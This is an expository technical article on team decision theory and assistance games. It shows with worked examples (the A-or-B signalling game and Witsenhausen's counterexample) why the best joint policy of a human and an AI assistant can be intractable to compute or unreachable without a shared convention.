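# Why the best joint policy for a human and an assistant can be impossible to compute or to reach

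## Optimizing a human and an assistant together

In decision theory, a team is a group of decision-makers who have the same interests but control different choices and may act on different information. A human and an AI assistant form a team when the assistant's only aim is to get the human what the human wants, which the human knows but the assistant has to infer, mostly from what the human does. Although the two never compete, they often do worse than their information allows. Finding the best way for the pair to behave can take more computation than anyone has. Even when it is easy to find, the pair may not reach it, because two parties who choose separately cannot be sure of settling on it together.

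The study of teams began in economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted a scientific account of organizations in general and started with teams because they are a particularly simple form of organization. In the same year, Radner and Marschak (1955) set out the theory in a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, which appeared in a journal in 1962. Radner (2018) places team theory between the theory of one person deciding under uncertainty and game theory.

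Engineers met the same difficulty in systems with several controllers, a subject called decentralized stochastic control. In its best-known result, *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that the usual linear rules can fail to be optimal in a problem with only two decisions when the second decision-maker lacks what the first one knew. In AI research, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model, now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what the reward depends on. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014) had treated the human as part of the assistant's environment. The 2016 model turned assistance into a team problem by making the human a second decision-maker with reasons to teach the robot.

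### Policies and two kinds of optimum

A policy is a rule that determines which action a party takes given what it knows. For example, the assistant's policy might be to bring coffee if the human walks to the kitchen and do nothing otherwise. The planner chooses policies for the human and the assistant before anyone learns what the human will want, so it judges each pair of policies by its expected shared reward. This is the average of the rewards the pair would earn in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is.

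The information structure specifies who knows what and when, so it determines what a policy can depend on. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) treats it as the feature that characterizes a decentralized system. It limits even a planner who writes the human's and the assistant's rules in advance. If the assistant cannot see what the human wants, the planner cannot give it a rule that begins "if the human wants coffee".

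When the human uses policy h and the assistant uses policy g, their expected shared reward is V(h, g). A pair (h, g) is a joint optimum if V(h, g) ≥ V(h′, g′) for every pair (h′, g′) that the information structure permits. A weaker condition is that neither party can increase the expected reward by changing only its own policy, so V(h, g) ≥ V(h′, g) for every h′ and V(h, g) ≥ V(h, g′) for every g′. A pair that meets this condition is a person-by-person optimum.

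When all players have the same payoff, the second definition is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, state that every joint optimum is a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not be a joint optimum. A joint optimum must be an equilibrium because if one party could improve the pair of strategies alone, that pair would not be the best. An equilibrium is not a joint optimum when the pair can be improved, but only if both parties change their strategies at once.

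Person-by-person optima attract attention because they are much easier to look for than joint optima. Researchers can hold the assistant's policy fixed and improve the human's, which is a problem with a single decision-maker and has good solution methods. They can then hold the human's policy fixed and improve the assistant's. But Mahajan and Mannan warn that a person-by-person optimum may perform arbitrarily worse than the joint optimum.

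### The assistance game in one round

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version in which each round is complete in itself. It has three steps:

1. The human observes θ, which stands for what the human wants, and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds with an action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward r, which depends on the two actions and on θ.

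The human's policy h turns a want into an action, h(θ). The assistant's policy g turns that action into a response, g(h(θ)). If θ comes from a known probability distribution, the expected shared reward is

V(h, g) = E[ r( h(θ), g(h(θ)); θ ) ],

where E denotes the average over θ. The human's policy appears twice in the formula. The human's action affects the reward directly, and it is also the assistant's only evidence about θ. An action that would be wasteful for a human working alone can therefore be worth taking with an assistant watching.

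The 2016 model has many rounds, a changing world and a θ that stays fixed throughout, which makes planning harder. The central difficulty arises even in a single round.

### A game with two wants

Suppose the human wants either A or B, each with probability one half. The human takes action 1 or action 2, and the assistant sees the action and then delivers A or B. Both receive a reward of 1 if the delivery is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus 0.2 if the human took action 2. The human's action is their only means of communication.

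Each party has four policies, so there are sixteen pairs. The table gives the expected shared reward of every one.

| Human's policy | Assistant always delivers A | Assistant always delivers B | Assistant reads 1 as A, 2 as B | Assistant reads 1 as B, 2 as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 for A, 2 for B | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.9** | −0.1 |
| 2 for A, 1 for B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | **0.9** |
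| Always 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best joint policy is worth 0.9. The human takes the penalized action for only one of the two wants, so the assistant can infer the want and always deliver correctly. That want comes up half the time, which makes the average penalty 0.1. The pair would earn 1 if the assistant could see the want directly. Because it can't, no choice of policies closes the gap, and a real pair should be measured against 0.9.

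In the top left cell, the human always plays 1 and the assistant delivers A whatever it sees. The pair earns 0.5, and neither party can improve on that alone. If the human starts to play 2 when they want B, the assistant still delivers A, so the change only reduces the payoff by 0.2. If the assistant starts responding to what the human plays, it learns nothing, since the human plays 1 for both wants. This pair of policies is therefore a person-by-person optimum, but it earns little more than half as much as the joint optimum.

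The assistant could change its response to action 2 without losing anything, because the human never plays that action. Suppose the assistant experiments by delivering B after action 2 with probability q, and A otherwise. A human who wants B then gains q by playing 2 but loses 0.2, so the human has no reason to signal until q exceeds 0.2. Up to that point, the pair remains at a person-by-person optimum and the assistant sees no benefit from experimenting. Once q exceeds 0.2, that human's best reply is to play 2, and the pair can climb to 0.9.

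The gap widens with the number of wants. Suppose there are ten equally likely wants and ten human actions, one with no penalty and nine with a penalty of 0.2 each. If the human uses a separate action for each want, the pair's expected reward is 0.82. If the human stays silent and the assistant always delivers the same item, the expected reward is 0.1, and again neither can improve it alone. As the number of wants grows, the expected reward from silence approaches zero while the joint optimum stays above 0.8. This is a small example of the problem Mahajan and Mannan warn about.

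The table also has two cells worth 0.9. Each represents a convention, a shared code that matches actions to wants. Action 2 means B under one convention and A under the other, and nothing in the game favors either. If the human adopts one and the assistant the other, the assistant misreads every signal and makes the wrong delivery every time. The human still incurs the penalty for action 2 half the time, so the pair earns −0.1.

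Suppose each party knows the whole table, sees that a convention is best, and picks one of the two conventions by a private coin toss. They match half the time, so their expected reward is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.4. That is below the 0.5 they would get by not communicating at all, even though both understand the game perfectly and aim for a best pair. If they match with probability m, their expected reward is m − 0.1, so trying for a convention does better than not communicating only when m is above 0.6.

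### Intractable and unreachable

A joint optimum is *intractable* when no feasible amount of computation will find it. It is *unreachable* when the human and the assistant have no way to arrive at it together, even if it is known.

The A-or-B game is easy to solve by checking all sixteen pairs of policies by hand. A larger game with N possible wants, M human actions and K assistant actions has M^N × K^M pairs, so twenty wants and ten actions on each side already give 10^30. A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, because a good algorithm may avoid checking most of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that searches only over assistant policies, since the human's best reply is easy to work out once the assistant's policy is fixed. Over many rounds, a single planner using this algorithm can guarantee an average reward close to 1 − 1/e,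 or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, under an assumption about complexity classes that most specialists accept. This limit concerns the worst case, and particular games may be much easier. The limit is purely computational, since it applies even when one planner controls both parties and they have nothing to agree on.

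The best joint policy can become unreachable when no single planner chooses both parties' actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes what happens when a theorist treats a common-payoff game as a problem for one decision-maker choosing joint actions. This preserves the optimal value, but when several joint actions are optimal, it doesn't specify which one each party will play its part in. In the A-or-B game, the optimal value is 0.9, but two parties who know only that value can still earn −0.1 by aiming for different optimal joint actions.

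Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the human and assistant can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They distinguish computing that pair from solving the game. Their method for computing the pair assumes that someone can program both actors, which they call clearly infeasible in reality. In a footnote, they leave the case of several optimal pairs to future work.

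The two failures call for different remedies. Faster computers and better approximations help when the optimum is intractable, but they don't help the two parties tossing coins, who would still find a tie. Those parties need something in common that picks out one convention, such as a conversation beforehand, a habit from earlier dealings, or an asymmetry in the task. If the human wanted A with probability 0.6, using the lower-reward action for B would earn 0.92, and using it for A would earn 0.88. Each party could then work out the better code alone, provided it trusted the other to do the same.

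Some tasks already have such a feature. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that exact solutions of assistance games are intractable in general, but they identify a class of games in which a single round of best responses reaches an optimal pair of policies. Their procedure starts from how the human would act with no assistant present. The assistant interprets the human's actions on that basis, the human adjusts to that interpretation, and the assistant adjusts once more. In their block-building example, a human working alone would make different moves for different target shapes, so the actions carry some information about the target before anyone tries to communicate. In the A-or-B game, a human alone would play the free action whichever outcome they wanted, so the assistant would learn nothing from it and the procedure would stay at 0.5.

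Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give separate learning algorithms for the human and the assistant that approach the same 63% benchmark over many rounds without a common planner. They approach it faster if the two agree in advance on a code the human can use to announce a change of policy. However, the result requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which simulates the planner and plays the human's half of the planner's answer. A designer can install the assistant's algorithm but has to persuade a person to follow the human's.

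## Information structures that make team problems easy or hard

The assistant in the A-or-B game sees what the human does but not what the human wants. This feature of the information structure largely explains why the pair can get stuck at 0.5. Under some other information structures, a pair that improves one policy at a time reaches the joint optimum, provided the cost function is well behaved. Control theorists have worked out when this happens.

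### Static and dynamic teams

A team is static if no member's action affects what another member observes, and dynamic otherwise. In a static team, everyone's information comes from chance events outside the team's control. Ho and Chu (1972) point out in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* that members of a static team may still observe and act at different times.

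Suppose a human and an assistant order supplies for a shared storeroom that serves two customers. The human knows x, the amount by which the first customer's demand differs from normal, and the assistant knows y, the same figure for the second customer. The two figures are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The human changes the standing order by u and the assistant changes it by v, and they want to keep the following cost low:

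(x + y − u − v)² + u² + v²

The first term penalizes a shortage or surplus, and the other two penalize changes to the order. Engineers usually minimize a cost, which is the same as maximizing its negative as a reward. The team is static if neither party sees the other's order before placing its own, and dynamic if the assistant sees the human's order first.

### What the later party knows

The standard classification sorts information structures into three classes by what each decision-maker knows about the information behind earlier actions. *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations* (Sanjari, Başar and Yüksel, 2021) defines the three classes compactly.

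An information structure is classical if each decision-maker knows everything that the earlier ones knew. For example, the human reads a customer's email and places an order, and the assistant then reads the same email, sees the order and books a delivery. One person with a perfect memory also fits the definition if we count that person as a new decision-maker at each decision.

A partially nested structure requires only that if one party's action affects what another observes, the second party also knows what the first knew when it acted. For example, two people might heat adjoining rooms. Each reads a thermometer every hour and sends the reading to the other, who receives it an hour later. Heat also takes an hour to pass through the wall. Neither person has the other's latest reading, so the structure is not classical. But by the time one person's heating affects the other's thermometer,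 the other has received the readings that guided the heating. Ho and Chu analyze a system of this kind and note that if a third system affects the first only through the second, its information can take two steps to reach the first. Static teams are always partially nested because no action affects anyone's observations.

In all other structures, which are called nonclassical, someone observes the effect of an action without knowing what the person who took it knew. For example, the human moves a meeting to Friday, and the assistant, which sees the new date but not the reason, has to decide whether to rebook a train. *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Başar, 2008) describes a minimal model of this class. One agent observes x and chooses an action, and a second agent observes that action with some noise but never x. The structure is the same if a single person makes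 both decisions and forgets x in between.

### Radner's theorem

Many results in this field concern linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems. "Linear" means each observation is a weighted sum of chance quantities and earlier actions. "Quadratic" means the penalty consists of squares and products, so missing a target by twice as much quadruples the penalty. "Gaussian" means the chance quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The storeroom problem is LQG if x and y are Gaussian.

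Jointly Gaussian variables and quadratic costs favor linear policies, which multiply an observation by a fixed number and add a constant. When two quantities are jointly Gaussian, the best estimate of one from the other is linear. When the cost is quadratic, the best action is a linear function of such estimates, as long as the other party's policy is linear and the action does not affect what that party observes.

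Radner's theorem, published in 1962, covers a wider class of static teams. Under its conditions, a person-by-person optimum with finite expected cost is a joint optimum, and it is the only one if the cost is strictly convex. The actions must be real numbers or lists of real numbers. For every outcome of the chance events, the cost must vary smoothly with the actions and be convex in them, which means that the cost of a weighted average of two sets of actions is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. A further technical condition keeps certain expectations finite. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) presents the theorem with later extensions.

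The proof compares a person-by-person optimum (h, g) with any other pair (h′, g′). Let the human follow (1 − t)h + th′ and the assistant follow (1 − t)g + tg′, and let F(t) be the expected cost for t from 0 to 1.

1. The team is static, so changing t does not change what anyone observes. For each outcome of the chance events, the two actions move in a straight line from the old pair to the new one.
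2. The cost is convex along each of these lines, and an average of convex functions is convex, so F is convex.
3. The cost is smooth, so the slope of F at t = 0 is the effect of the human's change plus the effect of the assistant's change. At a person-by-person optimum both effects are zero.
4. A convex curve that starts out flat never falls below its starting point, so the rival pair cannot cost less.

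In the storeroom, the human's best reply is u = (x − v̄)/2, where v̄ is the average of the assistant's changes. The assistant's best reply has the same form. Suppose the assistant begins by ordering 8 units too many on average. The human responds by ordering 4 too few, the assistant then orders 2 too many, and the human 1 too few. The errors shrink toward zero, and the policies converge to u = x/2 and v = y/2, with an expected cost of 1. A planner who saw both x and y could reduce the cost to 2/3, but no pair of policies can do better than 1 with the information the two parties have.

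The argument breaks down if the actions are discrete, because there is no straight line to move along. Suppose two parties choose whole numbers u and v, and the cost is 10(u − v)² + (u + v − 4)². At (0, 0) the cost is 16, and any change by one party alone raises it to at least 19, even though the cost at (2, 2) is 0. If they could use fractions, they could reach (2, 2) by taking turns. De Waal and van Schuppen (2000) ran into this problem in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, where networked computers decide where to run each task, and they had to replace convexity with a different property. A static structure is therefore not enough to make a team problem easy. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general static problem is NP-hard, a standard sign of intractability.

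A team problem can still be convex when the cost is nonconvex in some cases. Yüksel and Saldi give an example in which the cost is nonconvex in a tenth of cases, but neither party can tell those cases apart from a much larger group in which it is convex. The parties have to choose one action for all of these cases, and the average cost over them is convex.

### Passing on what you knew

Ho and Chu extended Radner's result to dynamic teams with a partially nested structure. Suppose the human observes x and plays u = h(x), and the assistant observes x and z = y + u, where y is random. The team is dynamic because the human's action affects what the assistant observes. But if the assistant knows the rule h, it can calculate u from x and subtract it from z to get y. Observing x and z is therefore as good as observing x and y, and since neither x nor y depends on anyone's action, the problem becomes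 static. In a larger team, the same subtraction works member by member, starting with those who act first.

In the LQG case, the static problem has exactly one optimal pair of policies, and both are linear. They remain linear in the original problem because the quantity the assistant subtracts is a linear function of x. The reduction to a static team does not require a quadratic cost, but the linearity of the optimal policies does. Rotkowitz (2008), in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality*, later showed that partial nesting also makes the search for the best linear policy a convex problem.

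The assistant can do the subtraction only if it knows h. Ho and Chu assume it does, because a team can agree on its rules in advance. Their result therefore makes the best pair easier to compute but does not explain how two parties without such an agreement would reach it. The human also has to follow the rule without randomizing, or the assistant could not work out u from x.

The reduction preserves joint optima, but Sanjari and colleagues show that it need not preserve person-by-person optima. Suppose both parties know x, which lies between −1 and 1. The human chooses u, and the assistant sees u and then chooses v. The cost is (u − x)² + (v − x)², which is lowest when both actions equal x. Now suppose the assistant chooses x if the human plays 0, and x + 2 otherwise. Moving away from 0 would lower the first term by at most 1 and raise the second by 4, so the human always plays 0. The assistant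 cannot improve either, because it already chooses x whenever the human plays 0. This pair of policies is therefore a person-by-person optimum but not a joint one, even though the structure is classical. In the static version, the assistant's action depends on x alone, so the human can move to x without changing it.

### Why an assistance game is nonclassical

In an assistance game, the human's action affects what the assistant observes, so a partially nested structure would require the assistant to know θ, as the human does. The assistant doesn't know θ, so the game is nonclassical. In the version with many rounds, the human knows everything the assistant knows, but the game is still nonclassical because the assistant never observes θ directly.

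Changing what the assistant sees in the A-or-B game changes both the class and the best result.

| What the assistant sees | Information structure | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Static | 0.5 |
| The human's action | Nonclassical | 0.9 |
| The human's action and the want | Classical | 1 |

The gain from 0.5 to 0.9 depends on a shared code. The static version offers no such gain, so there is nothing to coordinate.

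In the pairs worth 0.9, the assistant works out what the human wants. The game still isn't partially nested, because the definition has to hold for every policy the human might use, including always playing 1. Ho and Chu's assistant can always reason forward from the human's information to the human's action if it knows the human's rule. In an assistance game, the assistant has to reason backward from the action to θ, and it can fully determine θ only if the human uses a different action for each value of θ.

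### Nonclassical problems with linear solutions

Linear policies are not guaranteed to be optimal in LQG problems with a nonclassical information structure, but they may still be. In 1987 Bansal and Başar identified a group of these problems in which linear policies are optimal, namely those whose cost has no term containing the product of the two decisions. Başar compares two problems with the same information structure. In both, the first party observes x and chooses u₀, and the second observes u₀ plus noise and chooses u₁. All the quantities are single numbers, x and the noise are Gaussian, and k is a positive constant.

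In Witsenhausen's problem, the cost is k(u₀ − x)² + (u₁ − u₀)². Expanding the second square gives a product of u₀ and u₁, and nonlinear policies can beat every linear one. In the other problem, from communication theory, the cost is ku₀² + (u₁ − x)², which has no such product, and linear policies are optimal.

The second problem can be read as an assistance game in which x is what the human wants, u₀ is a signal whose penalty grows with its size, and u₁ is the assistant's attempt to match x. Suppose x and the noise both have variance 1. If the human's signal has an average square of α, the assistant's average squared error cannot be less than 1/(1 + α), because of an information-theoretic limit on how much it can learn through the noise. Linear policies reach this limit. With k = 0.25, the best choice is for the human to send u₀ = x and the assistant to halve what it observes, which gives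 an expected cost of 0.75.

Despite its linear solution, this problem is still hard in some respects. Yüksel and Saldi show that it is nonconvex. If the human always sends 0 and the assistant always plays 0, the cost is 1, and neither can lower it by changing policy alone. As in the A-or-B game, there are also two equally good codes, since the human could send −x and the assistant could reverse the sign. If the human uses one code and the assistant uses the other, the cost is 2.75.

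Başar notes that Bansal and Başar's condition does not generally extend to problems in which x and the actions are lists of numbers. Linear policies can be optimal even when there is a product term. Rotkowitz notes that this happens in Witsenhausen's problem for some values of its constants. Başar finds that linear policies are optimal for both parties in a version of that problem where their interests are opposed. Ho and Chu attribute a similar result for games of pure conflict to the absence of cooperation.

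### Why dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming is the standard method for planning sequences of decisions. A planner finds the best final action in every possible situation, values each situation accordingly, and uses those values to choose the action before it. For one decision-maker with a perfect memory, the situation can be a belief, meaning the probabilities of the possible states given everything the decision-maker has observed and done. The belief depends on past actions but not on the rule used to choose them, so the planner can find the best action for each belief separately.

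In the A-or-B game, the assistant makes the last decision. Suppose it has just seen action 2. If the human plays 2 only when they want B, the assistant should deliver B. If the human plays 2 only when they want A, it should deliver A. If the human always plays 2, either delivery is equally good. The assistant sees the same action in all three cases, so the planner cannot assign a value to this situation without knowing the human's policy. The planner also cannot choose the human's policy first, because the value of playing 2 depends on how the assistant will respond.

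A central difficulty of decentralized control, according to Mahajan and Mannan, is that the future reward one controller expects depends on the policies of the others. The planner therefore has to compare whole policies, whereas a single decision-maker could compare actions.

Dynamic programming works again if the planner holds the human's policy fixed, but improving one policy at a time can still leave the pair at 0.5. The common-information method avoids this with an imaginary coordinator that uses only what both parties know to choose a rule for each of them at every step.

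## Witsenhausen's counterexample

Witsenhausen's counterexample refuted a conjecture that some linear policy is always optimal in LQG problems. Earlier proofs covered only a single controller with perfect memory.

### The problem

The state of the system is a single number, such as a position on a line.

1. Chance draws the starting state X₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
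2. The first controller sees X₀ exactly and changes it by U₁, so the state becomes X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The change costs k²U₁².
3. The second controller sees Y = X₁ + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It sees neither X₀ nor U₁.
4. The second controller chooses U₂, its estimate of X₁, and the pair pays (X₁ − U₂)².

The expected cost is

J = k² E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²].

This is the cost from the previous section in different notation, with k² in place of k. The first controller knows X₀ exactly, but any change it makes to the state adds to the cost. The second controller's actions carry no such penalty, but it has only a noisy observation of the state. If it also knew X₀, the first controller could leave the state unchanged and the second could match it exactly, making the cost zero.

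Witsenhausen proved that for every positive k and every starting distribution with finite variance, some pair of policies attains the lowest possible cost. This needs proof because costs can approach a lower bound that no pair reaches. The proof starts with a sequence of pairs whose costs approach the bound. Whatever the second controller does, the first can use a rule that preserves order, so that a higher X₀ never leads to a lower X₁, without raising the cost. A sequence of such rules has a convergent subsequence, and the limiting pair attains the bound.

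The proof gives no practical way to find the best pair. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, note that there is still no closed-form solution. Witsenhausen also proved that the best pair is not linear for some values of k and σ, which takes only a short calculation to show.

### The best linear policies

Researchers usually compare solutions at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. At these values, the penalty for moving the state by 5 equals the penalty for an estimation error of 1.

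Suppose the first controller multiplies the state by a, so that X₁ = aX₀. The change is (a − 1)X₀, and its average square is 25(1 − a)². Multiplying by k² = 0.04 gives a first-stage cost of (1 − a)².

The second controller then has to estimate a Gaussian quantity with variance v = 25a² through noise with variance 1. Its best estimate is Y multiplied by v/(1 + v), which leaves an average squared error of v/(1 + v). The total is

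J(a) = (1 − a)² + 25a²/(1 + 25a²).

| a | Cost of the change | Cost of the estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.042 | 0.918 | 0.042 | **0.960** |
| 0.303 | 0.486 | 0.697 | 1.182 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.862 | 1.112 |
| 0.958 | 0.002 | 0.958 | **0.960** |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.962 | 0.962 |

The slope of J is zero where (a² − a + 0.04)(a³ + 0.04a − 0.04) = 0. The first factor gives the two minima, a = ½(1 ± √0.84), and the second gives the peak between them. J is exactly 0.96 at both minima. Witsenhausen showed that whenever kσ = 1 and k is below ½, the two minima are equal, with J = 1 − k².

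At a ≈ 0.04, the first controller almost cancels the state, so there is little left to estimate. At a ≈ 0.96, it barely changes the state and leaves nearly all the correction to the second controller. Sharing the correction equally, at a = 0.5, is worse than either, because the first controller is penalized for a substantial change, yet the state still varies much more than the noise. Zhu and Başar point out that even the best linear policies improve on a first controller that does nothing by only 0.16%.

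### Moving the state to one of two points

Now suppose the first controller moves the state to +5 if X₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average size of X₀, ignoring its sign, is 5√(2/π), or about 3.99. The average squared change is therefore

25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99 + 25 ≈ 10.1,

and multiplying by 0.04 gives a cost of about 0.404.

The second controller sees a number close to +5 or −5 and can almost always tell which point the state is at, because the noise pushes Y across zero only about three times in ten million. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, by Karlsson, Gattami and colleagues, compares published solutions and lists this policy's second-stage cost as 0.00002 and its total cost as 0.40425. That total is less than half the cost of the best linear policies.

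For example, suppose X₀ is 3. Under the linear policy with a ≈ 0.96, the first controller moves the state to about 2.87, and the second controller's estimate is typically off by about 1. Under the two-point policy, the first controller moves the state to 5 at a cost of 0.16, and the estimate is almost exact. Moving the state has a high cost when it starts near 0 or far beyond 5, but such starting states are uncommon, and the cost of the move is below 0.96 in about 94% of cases.

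The second controller can do so well because it has to estimate the state after the change, and the first controller can choose a state that is easy to estimate. By Witsenhausen's formula, the second controller's best estimate has an average squared error of 1 − I, where I is the Fisher information of Y, which is the average squared slope of the logarithm of Y's probability density. When the density consists of well-separated peaks no wider than the noise, I is close to 1, so the error is close to 0.

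Under a linear policy, Y follows a single bell curve with variance 1 + v, so its Fisher information I is 1/(1 + v). The first controller can raise I only by shrinking the state toward zero, which incurs a large control penalty. Under the two-point policy, Y follows two narrow bell curves centered on +5 and −5, so I is almost 1 even though X₁ has a variance of 25.

Witsenhausen got the idea from a simpler problem in which X₀ can only be +σ or −σ. When the penalty for changing X₀ is small, the first controller can either bring the two points close to zero, which leaves the second controller little to correct, or push them apart until the second controller almost never confuses them. The two-point policy applies the second approach to a Gaussian X₀.

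Moving the state to +4 or −4 works better than moving it to +5 or −5, because 4 is closer to the average size of X₀ and so the changes are smaller. Zhu and Başar give a short proof that this lowers the objective below 0.3742, and their numerical search puts the best two-point policy at about 0.3648. Policies with more points do better, and Karlsson and colleagues computed one with an objective of about 0.167.

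### Why both controllers have to change

If either controller's rule is linear, the other's best reply is also linear. Witsenhausen concluded that a pair of rules can beat the best linear pair only if both rules are nonlinear. The two linear minima are therefore person-by-person optima, meaning that neither controller can improve the result by changing only its own rule, even to a nonlinear one.

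The table shows the expected cost of mixing the two approaches.

| First controller | Second controller multiplies Y by 0.96 | Second controller guesses +5 or −5 from the sign of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies X₀ by 0.96 | 0.96 | 10.5 |
| Moves X₀ to +5 or −5 | 1.37 | **0.40** |

If only the first controller switches to two points, it is penalized for making large changes that the second controller doesn't use. If only the second controller switches, it guesses ±5 even though the state could be almost anywhere. Both controllers have to switch together, moving from the top left cell to the bottom right in one step, as in the A-or-B game.

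The two controllers also have to agree on where the points are. If the first uses ±4 and the second guesses ±5, almost every estimate misses by 1 and the cost rises to about 1.37.

### How far linear policies can fall behind

If k shrinks while kσ stays at 1, the best linear cost approaches 1 and the cost of this two-point policy, which moves the state to ±σ, approaches 0.404, so the ratio of the linear cost to the two-point cost never exceeds about 2.5. Mitter and Sahai (1999), in *Information and control*, proved that the ratio can grow without bound when the policy uses more points.

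Their quantizing policies round the state to the nearest of many evenly spaced points, with distance d between neighbors.

1. The first controller never moves the state by more than d/2, so its cost is at most k²d²/4, however large σ is.
2. The second controller picks the point nearest to Y. It is wrong only if the noise exceeds d/2 in size, and its expected squared error shrinks rapidly toward zero as d grows.
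3. Now let k shrink while kσ stays at 1, and let d grow slowly enough that kd still goes to zero. Both costs vanish, while the best linear cost, 1 − k², approaches 1.

*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives a numerical case with k = 0.01 and σ = 500. The best linear policy has a cost close to 1. Rounding to points 9.92 apart has a cost of 0.00089, more than a thousand times lower.

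Grover and colleagues also proved that every pair of policies has a cost of at least 0.00032 in this case. The cost of rounding is therefore within a factor of three of the best possible, even though nobody knows exactly what the best policy is. In their numerical comparisons across other values of k and σ, the cost of a suitable rounding policy is never more than eight times their lower bound. So a reasonably good pair of policies is much easier to find than the best one.

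Witsenhausen derived an earlier lower bound by supposing that both controllers are told the size of X₀, so that only its sign remains private. The extra information cannot raise the best cost, and it reduces the problem to the simpler one with two possible starting points. Averaging the best cost of that problem over all sizes of X₀ gives a lower bound for the original problem. Grover and colleagues found this bound too loose to be useful when k is small and σ is large, which is where rounding has the greatest advantage.

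*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) determines for which values of k and σ linear policies are optimal, and the benchmark values are not among them. A nonlinear policy can also outperform the best linear one when the two linear minima are not tied. Başar reports such a case with k² = 0.01 and σ² = 80, in which the best linear policy has a cost of 0.792 and a policy close to the two-point one has a cost of 0.331.

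### The human as first controller

The counterexample can be read as a problem between a human who knows what they want and an assistant who sees only what they do. Suppose the human would ideally leave work at time X₀, measured from five o'clock in units of ten minutes, and actually leaves at X₁. Leaving earlier or later than the ideal time is a minor nuisance. The assistant has to book a taxi for the moment the human walks out. It estimates X₁ from how far the human has got with packing up, and is typically off by ten minutes. If the taxi is early or late, someone has to wait.

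With k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the expected cost is 0.962 if the human always leaves at the ideal time and the assistant makes the best estimate. If the human instead leaves only on the hour, with the hours 6 units apart, the expected cost falls to about 0.22. The human's adjustments contribute about 0.12 and the assistant's mistakes about 0.10. The human gives up some convenience, and the assistant can book a taxi for the right time even though it sees the human no more clearly than before.

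This is a one-round assistance game in which θ is X₀, the human's action is X₁, the assistant's action is U₂, and the reward is minus the cost. The only difference from the earlier version is that the assistant sees the human's action through noise. Without the noise, the human could leave at the ideal time, the assistant could match it exactly, and the cost would be zero.

The comparison fits tasks where the assistant has to match what the human does, as in the taxi example, better than tasks where it has to deliver what the human wants, as in the A-or-B game. Suppose the taxi had to come at X₀ instead, perhaps to collect a parcel that would be ready then. The cost would be k²(X₁ − X₀)² + (X₀ − U₂)², which has no product of the two decisions. Linear policies would then be optimal, by the result Başar describes, and the human would gain nothing by rounding to the hour.

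### Other noise and other costs

Human behavior is unlikely to look like a clean signal with Gaussian noise, and people do not measure inconvenience as a squared quantity. John Doyle, a control theorist, questioned whether the counterexample was relevant to engineering at all. Grover and Sahai replied in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) by changing the counterexample's assumptions.

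They first simplified the case for rounding by replacing the Gaussian noise with noise that can never exceed a known bound. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and is equally likely to take any value between −√3 and √3. The first controller can round the state to points 2√3 apart, and the second can then always identify the right point. Rounding moves the state by at most √3, so at k = 0.2 the cost is at most 0.04 × 3 = 0.12. The cost of any pair of linear policies is still at least 0.96, because it depends only on the variances.

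The choice of cost matters more. Grover and Sahai discuss a result by Rotkowitz for a criterion based on the worst case instead of the average. Under this criterion, a policy's score is the largest possible ratio of its cost to the combined squared size of the starting state and the noise. Linear policies are then optimal, so signaling has no advantage.

Grover and Sahai object that this criterion makes the controllers prepare for noise of any size, when engineers usually have a rough idea of how large it can be. If the controllers know that the noise stays below √3, and the criterion is the largest possible cost without the division, rounding again does better than any linear pair. Rounding to the same points guarantees a cost of at most 0.12. The only linear pair with a finite guarantee leaves the state alone and takes Y as the estimate, and its cost can come arbitrarily close to 3. The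 benefit of signaling therefore depends on the pair knowing something about how large the noise is likely to be, but not on Gaussian noise or averaging.

### Adding speech

A human could tell the assistant when they plan to leave. Doyle raised the same objection about controllers, since engineers can often install a communication link between them. If the link is instant, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity, linear policies are optimal and the controllers don't need to signal through the state.

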